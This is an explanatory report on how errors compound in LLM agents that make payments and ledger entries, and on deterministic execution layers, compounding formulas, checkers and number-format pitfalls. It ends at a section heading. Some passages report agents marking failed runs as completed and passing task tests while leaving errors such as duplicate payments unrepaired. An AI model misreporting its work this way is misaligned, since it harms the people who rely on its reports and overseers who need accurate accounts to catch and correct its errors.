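# Error accumulation in AI agents that carry out financial actions, and whether they have a deterministic execution layer

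## What a financial agent does, and three meanings of deterministic execution

A financial agent is a computer system in which a large language model carries out tasks that involve money, such as paying invoices, posting ledger entries or placing trades. A language model on its own only produces text, but it becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop, so that it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Companies are now connecting these agents to real funds. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists products that let agents buy things through payment networks and bank accounts, and efforts to give them money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a digital bank's payment agent, which extracts the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference from a customer's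 message and passes them on for validation and execution.

Even a simple payment takes several steps, and most steps rely on figures from earlier ones, so a wrong figure near the start can carry through to the final transfer. A common safeguard is a deterministic execution layer, which is conventional software between the model and the money that computes, checks and executes by fixed rules. Whether current models already contain something equivalent, or need software around them to provide it, depends on which of three meanings of "deterministic" is used.

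### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a loop in which the model requests operations and ordinary software runs them. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that describes the inputs the tool accepts. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. The software reads the call, runs the operation and returns the result, which the model uses as input when it writes its next output. The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call.

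"The model never runs anything on its own," the guide states. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code, but that is still software acting on the model's request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same arrangement for the models it hosts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* introduces a way for GPT-6, a recent model, to keep reasoning while a tool runs, but the customer's application still runs the tool.

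The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its records. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent payments on blockchains, similarly distinguishes between the model, which generates candidate actions; the agent, which is the software that turns them into real ones; and the blockchain, where payment happens.

### One supplier payment

Suppose a US company receives an invoice for €12,400.00 from a German supplier, Weber Pumpen GmbH. The supplier accepts dollars at the day's rate, which is 1.0850 dollars to the euro, and gives a 2% discount for payment within ten days. The full price is 12,400.00 × 1.0850 = $13,454.00. The discount is $269.08, so the correct payment is $13,184.92. An agent might handle it like this:

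| Step | What the model writes | What ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | A request to open the file, then the supplier's name, the amount and the terms | Extracts the text of the document and returns it |
| Find the vendor | A search for the name, then the vendor number it picks from the results | Searches the vendor database and returns matching records |
| Convert the currency | The amount, the two currencies and a date | Returns the rate, or the converted amount |
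| Apply the discount | The discounted amount, or a request to a calculator | Computes the discount, if the model asked for it |
| Fill in the payment call | Vendor number, account, amount, currency and reference | Checks the format of each field and sends the payment |
| Post the ledger entry | The accounts to debit and credit, with an amount for each | Stores the entry if debits equal credits |
| Reconcile | Which bank line belongs to which ledger entry | Fetches both sets of lines and records the match |

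Whoever builds the harness decides how much of the work falls in the right-hand column. If the currency tool returns only a rate, the model may do the multiplication in its own text. It may also work out the discount in its own text, even when a calculator is available.

The checks in the last three rows can also miss a wrong payment. Suppose the model swaps two digits and pays $13,148.92. It then posts a debit of $13,454.00 to the supplier's account, a credit of $13,148.92 to the bank account and a credit of $305.08 for the discount. The entry balances, and reconciliation finds nothing because the bank line and the ledger both came from the same wrong figure. The mistake shows only when someone compares the payment with the invoice and its terms.

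Ordinary software also doesn't always carry out a call as the model wrote it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) tested agents that reach their tools through command shells, the programs that pass typed commands to an operating system. With one way of launching tools from PowerShell, a Windows shell, the software altered 737 of the 1,165 calls that the model qwen3-coder-plus wrote, and in 662 of those it damaged a value containing a space. A company name such as "Weber Pumpen GmbH" could be damaged in the same way. Models then tended to revise commands that had been correct. In the study's harder test programs, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. These were computing tasks rather than payments, and a payment service that takes JSON directly avoids this fault, but the path between model and tool still needs testing.

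### How an amount gets from one call to the next

A digit can change because of how the model reads and writes text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for short pieces of text, and the model produces new tokens one after another. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, a step called sampling. A figure like 13184.92 can take several tokens.

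All the information the model is given, plus its own output, must fit into its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request. After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

So when the currency tool returns 13454.00, the figure enters the prompt as text. The model has no variable to store it in, so it has to generate the digits again, token by token, to put the amount into the next call. It will usually copy a short figure correctly, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this. In a long run, the original figure may no longer be in the prompt. Bolin describes how Codex replaces a conversation that grows past a set size with a shorter list of items that represents it.

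*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) calls this way of handing over a value pass-by-copy. The alternative is pass-by-reference, where the model receives a short label and the value itself stays in the program's memory. The payment call would then contain a label such as "result 4", and software would look up the amount. The digits could no longer change on the way, but the model could still write "result 3" and pay the undiscounted price.

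Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* makes a related argument about the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Usually, every intermediate result passes through the model, and Anthropic warns that models may make more copying mistakes when documents are large or data is complex. It proposes that the model write a short program that calls the tools, so that values pass directly from one tool to the next. OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer this as a feature. In OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the program holds intermediate results while it runs, and Anthropic's version also keeps them out of the context window. The model no longer has to copy these values, but it still samples the program's text, so it could write a discount as 0.2 instead of 0.02, and the program would pass on the wrong value unchanged.

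*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) applies the idea in a payment system led by Mastercard. Software checks the card number a user types, using the card industry's standard checksum, and saves it in a variable. Later steps fetch it from there, so no model has to write it out again. The models still had to recognise what the user wanted and start the right procedure. On 250 simulated payment requests, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, succeeded every time. Magistral, a smaller open-weight model, succeeded on only 3.2%, because the work stopped before the payment procedure began. Fixed storage protected the card details but did not help the models start the payment procedure. These are old models, and the payment functions were stand-ins.

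### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers use "deterministic" for three different properties. A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It is exact if its calculations are correct to the minor unit, the smallest unit in which it records a currency, such as the cent. It enforces its rules if it cannot execute an action that breaks them. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

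The first meaning of deterministic execution is repeatability, and a repeatable output can still be wrong. Cohere, a model provider, tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed (a number that fixes the random draws) will return the same tokens, though updates to the model may break this. If a seeded model misreads the Weber invoice as €14,200.00, it will make the same mistake on every run, and nothing will block the payment.

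An agent whose arithmetic is exact can still pay different amounts for the same invoice. Suppose it sends all its arithmetic to a decimal calculator, but converts the invoice at the exchange rate for the invoice date on one run and for the payment date on the next. Both results are right to the cent, yet the payments differ and no rule stops either. An agent can also compute an exact result and then not use it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) re-ran 11,007 calls that agents had made to a chemistry simulator and compared what each agent had computed with the answer it gave. When the harness returned a short outline of the simulator's long reports instead of the full text, agents computed the right value about as often as before but gave it as their answer less often.

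With enforcement alone, a payment service might refuse any transfer that is above $20,000 or goes to an account missing from the vendor database, whatever the model outputs. But the agent might still write $13,184.92 on Monday and $13,148.92 on Tuesday, and both payments would go out. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses the term "compliant lie" for an output that meets every format and limit but is still the wrong thing to do. Its example is a customer who asks to cancel a subscription and gets a 15% discount instead.

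Such errors make later failures more likely. When *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, the share of runs that ended in error rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But a format check would have passed the wrong value whichever model was used.

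The short answer to the main question, then, is that a language model by itself guarantees none of the three in normal service.

The usual control for repeatability was temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into sampling. In a 2025 reference page, Anthropic warned that even at a temperature of zero results "will not be fully deterministic". Several newer models have dropped the setting. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* lists an error for any request that changes the temperature from its default, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same error for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting for GPT-6 Astra. Cohere is an exception in offering a seed for repeatability, within the limits given in its documentation.

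A model may get a multiplication right nearly every time, but it produces the digits by sampling, so the result isn't guaranteed to be exact. A spending limit in the prompt is just more text for the model to read, so it makes an excessive payment less likely but cannot enforce the limit by blocking one. The closest thing to a built-in guarantee is an option such as Anthropic's strict tool use, which makes the arguments of a tool call match the schema. It can ensure that the amount is a number, but not that it is the correct number.

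Software around the model can apply and enforce rules exactly, but only those someone has written down. Embat, which sells treasury software, describes one such design. Its program first compares a new transaction with the customer's past ones and applies a category directly if the match is clear. Otherwise the model proposes a category, which a person must accept before it reaches the ledger. This is the vendor's own account, and it gives no error rates. The software can enforce these steps, but errors can still get through because a person can accept a bad suggestion, and fixed code will process a wrong argument if no rule covers it.

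### Why mistakes cost more in finance

An agent can recover from some errors because the model sees the error message and tries again on the next turn of its loop. This works for a coding agent, which can restore an earlier version of a file. A payment is harder to undo after settlement, the point at which a transfer or trade becomes final. Getting the money back then generally requires a second payment in the other direction, and the recipient may refuse or may have disappeared, so the agent may notice its mistake too late to correct it. How much protection remains depends on the payment method. Card payments have a dispute process, wire transfers usually offer much less protection, and on a public blockchain often nobody can reverse a transfer.

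Ledger entries are easier to correct, but someone has to find the error first, and meanwhile other work builds on it. One month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. If the agent pays Weber Pumpen but posts the payment against another vendor, Weber's invoice still looks unpaid, and an agent that reads the ledger correctly next month may pay it again. The wrong balances also go into cash forecasts and tax figures.

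Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects firms to use agents in the near term as supervised assistants and tightly constrained execution modules. The evidence on whether that caution is warranted, and on which constraints work, comes from theory, controlled experiments, repeatability tests, benchmarks, live deployments and accidents, trials of software that checks figures or holds back payments, and existing financial rules.

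## How errors multiply along a chain of steps

A payment is correct only if every step behind it was correct, so a low error rate per step can still produce a high error rate per payment. Two formulas describe this effect, but they depend on assumptions that real agents only partly meet, and they weight all errors equally, regardless of how much money each one moves.

### The compounding formula

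Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly given the state it started from. If p is the same at every step, the chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting t steps right is p^t. A run of 20 steps succeeds 82% of the time with p = 0.99 and 98% of the time with p = 0.999.

The same equation gives the horizon length, which is the number of steps an agent can complete without error at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so t = ln(s) / ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model is able to finish. But the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises:

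| Step accuracy | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

The 50% horizon is always about 69 times the 99% horizon, whatever the step accuracy.

The payment to Weber Pumpen took seven steps. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would get about 93% of such payments right, so a company making 1,000 of them a month would have about 68 wrong payments. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it would have about seven. To have only one wrong payment a month, the agent could make only about one error in 7,000 steps.

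### Errors that depend on one another

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration. They assume that errors are independent, that step accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself.

Errors in a chain of agents are not independent. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks between agents, calls the p^t calculation useful "only as intuition", because later agents reuse the values that earlier ones produced. In one of its examples, an invented discount leads to a wrong invoice. This dependence is a smaller problem for the formula than it may seem, because the formula gives the chance of a run with no errors. A run therefore counts as failed at its first error, and whatever follows from that error changes only the amount of damage.

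Errors also cluster, because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose half of a company's invoices never cause an error and the other half cause an error in 2% of steps. The average step accuracy is still 0.99, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if all invoices were equally hard. All the failures come from the hard invoices, 87% of which fail.

Risk can be just as uneven within a single output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of it, and replaces p^t with a formula that has two error rates:

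P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and other tokens. In a payment call, the key tokens would be the digits of the amount and the account number. If 5 of 100 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the other 95 have a 0.001% error rate, the output is correct 95% of the time. On this view, a long run is risky only if it contains many points where a mistake is likely.

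### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The assumption of constant accuracy has caused the most debate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents mainly on software tasks and rates each task by how long a human needs for it. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. Under this model, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Tasks must be about a third as long for the agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, and about a seventieth as long for it to succeed 99% of the time.

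Ord gave up this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The value of k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate means that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones, because more of the failures happen early. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99% success on tasks of up to about nine minutes. With k at 0.6, that falls to about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the flexible curve and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that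 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and payments need at least that level of reliability.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that these success curves cannot establish that failure rates fall within a task. Each task has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape as a failure rate that falls within each task. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of steps for half of its invoices and on 0.1% of steps for the rest. At the first step, about 5% of runs fail. After 30 steps, nearly all the hard invoices have failed, so only about 0.5% of the remaining runs fail at the next step. The overall failure rate has fallen tenfold, although the rate for each invoice has stayed the same. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

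Zhao also tested this directly by having Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, work through chains of simple calculations in which each result fed the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In a later experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Both models are small and neither was working as an agent. Still, the result is a reason not to raise accuracy from short tests to the power t, because the same step can be harder inside a longer task. A model's own earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning.

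### Do agents correct themselves?

Agents fix many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in recordings of agents doing computer and web tasks. The agents had corrected 725 of them, often within a few steps. In *LH-Bench* (2026), coding agents fixed 70% of 590 errors. They fixed more than 85% when a compiler or similar tool gave a clear message, but only 17% when they got an ambiguous signal about configuration.

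Agents recover much less often when nothing alerts them to the error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made during ordinary tasks and had 12 models continue from just after each one. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its cases without help and in 27% with repair guidance. These figures are lower because some of the errors were impossible to undo, but even on errors with a known fix, the best model recovered in only 54% of cases with guidance. Agents can also finish a task without repairing the damage. In a simulated set of personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, which in some runs was a duplicate payment.

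*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports similar results for long tasks that span several applications. GPT 5.5 recovered from 22% of its own failures and Claude Opus 4.8 from 24%. The six models in the study took an average of 9 to 42 steps to detect that something was wrong. A payment agent that needed nine steps would detect the problem only after the seven-step Weber payment had gone out.

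Agents often have the information they need to catch an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

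A wrong payment is usually a silent error, because the bank reports success whether or not the amount is right. So it is safer to plan for the low recovery rates than for the 70% that coding agents reach.

### Adding a checker

The usual remedy is to have a program or second model check each step before the next one begins. If the checker catches a fraction c of the errors and they are then corrected, the error rate per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − c), where p is the probability that a step is correct without checking. With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run drops to about 50% rises from 69 to 693.

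The same formula applies to an agent that checks its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that solve computing tasks by typing commands. The agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, or about 30% of all wrong solutions. With c at 0.3, the 50% horizon would grow only from 69 steps to 99. Only 52% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were correct.

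Checkers also raise false alarms. Over 1,000 steps, an agent with a 1% error rate makes ten errors on average. A checker that catches nine of them but also rejects 2% of correct steps will stop about 20 correct ones. If people have to review every alarm, they will find that most are false and may start approving the flagged steps without looking.

The formula also needs the right value of c, which is the share of this particular agent's errors that the checker catches. A similar model tends to miss the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, analyse two models that judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept fractions e₁ and e₂ of the false claims, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

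e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both models accept only 0.5% of false claims. If every claim that fools the better model also fools the other, both accept 5%, and the weaker model has added nothing. At a correlation of 0.25, about the level Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' text answers, the figure is 2.1%, or four times what independence would give.

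Choosing a checker from another model family does little to reduce shared errors. In one comparison, based on the models' internal activity instead of their answers, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, shared errors rose slightly.

Other tests also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Having a model check its own answers is even less reliable. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions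 about medical images, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

Repeating a check has limits for the same reason. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example where half the answers are right initially and a single check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right, but with a correlation of 0.3 between checks, only 95.3% would be. The errors that survive the first check are mostly ones the checker is prone to miss, so each further check catches a smaller share. More checks of the same kind will not remove any errors that the checker never catches.

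A checker can also miss more errors when it comes later in the chain. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses. GPT-4o, an older model that judged the text without seeing the source documents, flagged 72% of them after the first agent but only 51% after the fourth. By then, a wrong cost figure might have become a percentage change, and then part of a sentence about rising costs.

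### How large the error is

The formulas so far treat all errors alike. Suppose Weber Pumpen sends a second invoice, for €12,480.50 with no discount, on a day when the euro is worth $1.0837. The correct payment is $13,525.12. Here are three ways to get it wrong:

| Mistake | Amount paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rounds the exchange rate to 1.08 | $13,478.94 | $46.18 too little |
| A system returns the amount in cents, as 1352512, and the agent reads it as dollars | $1,352,512.00 | 100 times too much |
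| The invoice says "12.480,50", as is normal in Germany, and software that expects US format stops at the comma and reads 12.48 | $13.52 | About 1,000 times too little |

Each of these counts as one error in p^t, but they also affect later steps differently. Some add, some multiply and some change a decision.

Rounding errors in a ledger add together. If software rounds 1,000 entries to the nearest cent, each entry is off by at most half a cent. Some are too high and others too low, so the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by only about 9 cents. If the software always rounds down, they don't cancel, and the total is about $5 too low.

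A wrong rate, percentage or unit makes every amount calculated with it wrong by the same factor. Using 1.08 instead of 1.0837 costs the supplier $46 on this invoice but would cost $37,000 on invoices worth €10 million. If the result of one calculation is used in the next, the error factors multiply. A forecast that assumes 5% annual growth instead of 4% is 1% too high after one year and 10% too high after ten. *CIFQA* (2026), which describes a system for answering financial questions, lists the build-up of rounding differences over several steps among the typical failures of language models. The system avoids such failures by passing all calculations to conventional software. Rounding only at the end also helps, because the error from rounding a rate early carries into every later calculation.

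Even a small error can also matter if it pushes an amount across a threshold. If payments above $13,500 need a manager's approval, a $46 error that reduces a payment from the correct $13,525.12 to $13,478.94 lets the whole payment go through without that approval. Similarly, a date that is wrong by one day can lose a 2% discount.

Thresholds can also catch errors, but usually only in one direction. A $20,000 limit would stop the $1,352,512 payment but not the $13.52 one.

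### Number formats and units

Many of the largest errors come from figures that are correct in one convention and wrong in another:

| What the agent reads | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 12.480 | 12,480 in Germany | 12.48 in the United States |
| 5000 minor units | $50.00 | ¥5,000, because the yen has no smaller unit |
| 100000000 base units | 100 USDC, a dollar-backed token that usually has six decimals | 0.0000000001 ether, which has 18 decimals |
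| 03/04/2026 | 3 April in most of Europe | 4 March in the United States |
| 71200 | $71,200 | $71.2 billion, in a table that counts in millions |

Decimal separators are the most familiar source of error. "12.480" could mean either 12,480 or 12.48, and both are plausible invoice amounts. "12.480,50" is easier to interpret because no US figure has a comma after the point. Swiss documents often use an apostrophe for thousands, as in 12'480.50, and French ones use a space, which may split the number in two when software extracts the text.

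Currencies differ in how many decimal places they use. The yen and the Korean won have none in ISO 4217, the international standard for currency codes, while the Kuwaiti dinar has three. A program that always divides by 100 will turn ¥5,000 into ¥50 and 5,000 fils (5 dinars) into 50 dinars.

Blockchain tokens vary more widely because each token's creator chooses its number of decimals. Mistaking six decimals for 18 changes an amount by a factor of a trillion. If the error makes the amount larger, the transfer will normally fail because the account doesn't hold that much. An error of two decimals is more dangerous because the account may well hold 100 times the intended amount.

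A numeric date is ambiguous between day-first and month-first order only when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 days a year. An agent that confuses the two orders can therefore pass a test on the 25th but fail on the 3rd. It may then fetch the exchange rate for the wrong day or miss a payment deadline.

Rounding rules differ between programs. Excel's ROUND function turns 0.125 into 0.13, while Python's built-in round function gives 0.12, because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit. The result also depends on when software rounds. German sales tax of 19% on three items at €0.99 each comes to €0.57 if software rounds the tax on each item, but €0.56 if it rounds only the total. A one-cent difference can stop a payment from matching its invoice.

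Format differences can also make checking software miss errors. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the program that tracked the planted errors missed about 3% of them because it had stored a figure as 71200 while the text gave it as $71.2B. An agent that misreads the format of one German invoice will probably misread the next, and a checker that follows the same convention as the agent will approve both.

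### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of each error multiplied by its cost, summed over all errors.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments like the second one to Weber Pumpen. It uses the rounded exchange rate in 200 of them and reads cents as dollars in one. These frequencies are invented for illustration. The 200 small errors total $9,236. The large one overpays by $1,338,987, about 145 times that total. Even if the company recovered 90% of the overpayment, it would lose about $134,000. Yet removing the large error would lower the agent's error rate only from 2.01% to 2.00%, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how safe the agent is.

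The cost of an error also depends on where the money ends up. A company that pays $13.52 instead of $13,525.12 loses little, because it still has the rest of the money and can pay it later, perhaps with a late fee. A payment to the wrong account can cost the full amount, even if the amount is correct. Average losses can also understate the risk to a small firm, which may not survive a single large loss. An agent called Lobstar Wilde, for instance, gave away a large holding of tokens in one mistaken transfer.

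Testing is a poor way to find rare errors. An error that happens once in 10,000 payments has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. To be 95% confident that the error is rarer than once in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 test payments without a single case. A fixed limit on payment size caps the loss from each faulty payment, even if nobody knows how often the error occurs.

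## Controlled experiments on long chains of simple steps

When an agent gets a payment wrong, it is often hard to tell why. It may have chosen the wrong steps, lacked a fact such as the discount terms, or had the right plan and all the facts but made a mistake carrying out the plan. A few experiments isolate the last kind of failure by giving the model the plan and the facts. Models that performed a single step almost perfectly still made mistakes as the number of steps grew. Reasoning before each answer helped a lot in one experiment and hardly at all in another.

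### A running total

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn (one exchange with the model), the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57. An agent does something similar when it pays a batch of invoices and keeps track of the remaining balance.

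The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open-weight models, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would get through 15 turns without a mistake in 86% of runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that did equally well on the first turn, so a one-step test is a poor way to choose a model for long tasks.

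The models made almost no mistakes over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When the prompt supplied each number and the models had to add it to a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The hard part was keeping the total up to date, which a conventional program does by storing it in a variable. The pattern was the same at a temperature of zero, so random sampling was probably not the main cause.

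### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could have happened because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with artificial ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

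When the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, so self-conditioning also reduced it. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors.

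Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it matters mainly when each step has its own consequences. For example, an agent that handles 100 invoices in one session and gets the discount wrong on the twelfth may become more likely to get later discounts wrong.

Thinking models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, may largely avoid the problem. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. They showed this only for Qwen3, so it may not hold for every thinking model. Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove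 the problem.

Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total. A payment agent also needs a record of the invoices it has already paid, which software would have to store separately. Asking the models to recheck their earlier totals was less successful. Gemma 3 did better at first but filled its context window sooner, while the Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

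There is weaker evidence that the same thing happens to agents in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks described in text). These estimates depend on judgement, because it is often unclear which step was wrong in such tasks.

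### How many steps fit into one turn

In another version of the test, the prompt named many words at once and the model had to return their sum. The score was the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could handle more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Thinking models did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success |
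|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

All four models date from 2025, so the table is not a guide to current systems. An 80% success rate is also much too low for payments. If error rates were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 steps, and the horizon at 99% success would be only 98 steps for GPT-5 and 19 for Claude Sonnet 4. These conversions are rough, because error rates may not be constant and each model had only 20 to 50 runs.

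A model could in theory learn to add a list of numbers all at once instead of one after another. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which probably has no such shortcut. The models could not reliably multiply even two small matrices without reasoning, but could multiply considerably more with it.

The running-total test treats any mistake as final, but an agent may be able to repair some. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a Python program step by step. Automatic tests checked each step, and a model that failed had one chance to fix its code. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered most often. But some smaller models recovered well despite completing shorter chains, so the length of chain a model can handle doesn't show how well it corrects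 itself.

### Counting identical letters

Thinking helped far less in an even simpler task. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants to count identical letters in a list, such as "a, a, a, a", without using tools.

The test starts with rows of about 32 letters. If a model's average error over 16 rows is below 5% of the row length, the test moves on to longer rows. Otherwise, it narrows down the length at which the model begins to fail. Every model had a limit far below the length of text it could accept, though newer models often had higher limits.

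The models typically counted correctly up to their limit and then failed suddenly. Beyond that limit, they often answered with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far off. Such answers don't show that the model has lost count, so if an agent counted the lines of a payment file in its own text, a reader could easily mistake a guess for a real count.

Dai and Fan also looked for a counter inside Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 letters. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that rose with the count and disappeared when the model began to fail. When they replaced part of this activity with activity from a run with a different count, the model's answer changed, so the pattern helped produce the answer. But it was not a general counter. In several of the models tested, changing the letter or separator changed the limit, which would not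 happen with a program that counts items. On this evidence, models have no built-in equivalent of the counter in a deterministic execution layer.

Reasoning versions of the models often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions, but their limits rose only slightly or fell. Dai and Fan conclude that the model loses the count while reading the row, and that later reasoning can't restore it. This seems to conflict with the running-total results. The results may differ because a model can write down different words one by one and keep track of which it has processed, while identical letters give it nothing to mark its place. In payment data, a list of invoices from different suppliers is more like the words, and a file with hundreds of identical subscription charges is more like the letters.

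GPT-5.4 mini also made more counting errors when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question in the same prompt than when the prompt contained irrelevant code of similar length. An agent that counts payments while working out how to classify them may face the same difficulty. If the builder of the harness anticipates this problem, they can add a one-line program that counts the payments exactly.

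### Editing a ledger 20 times

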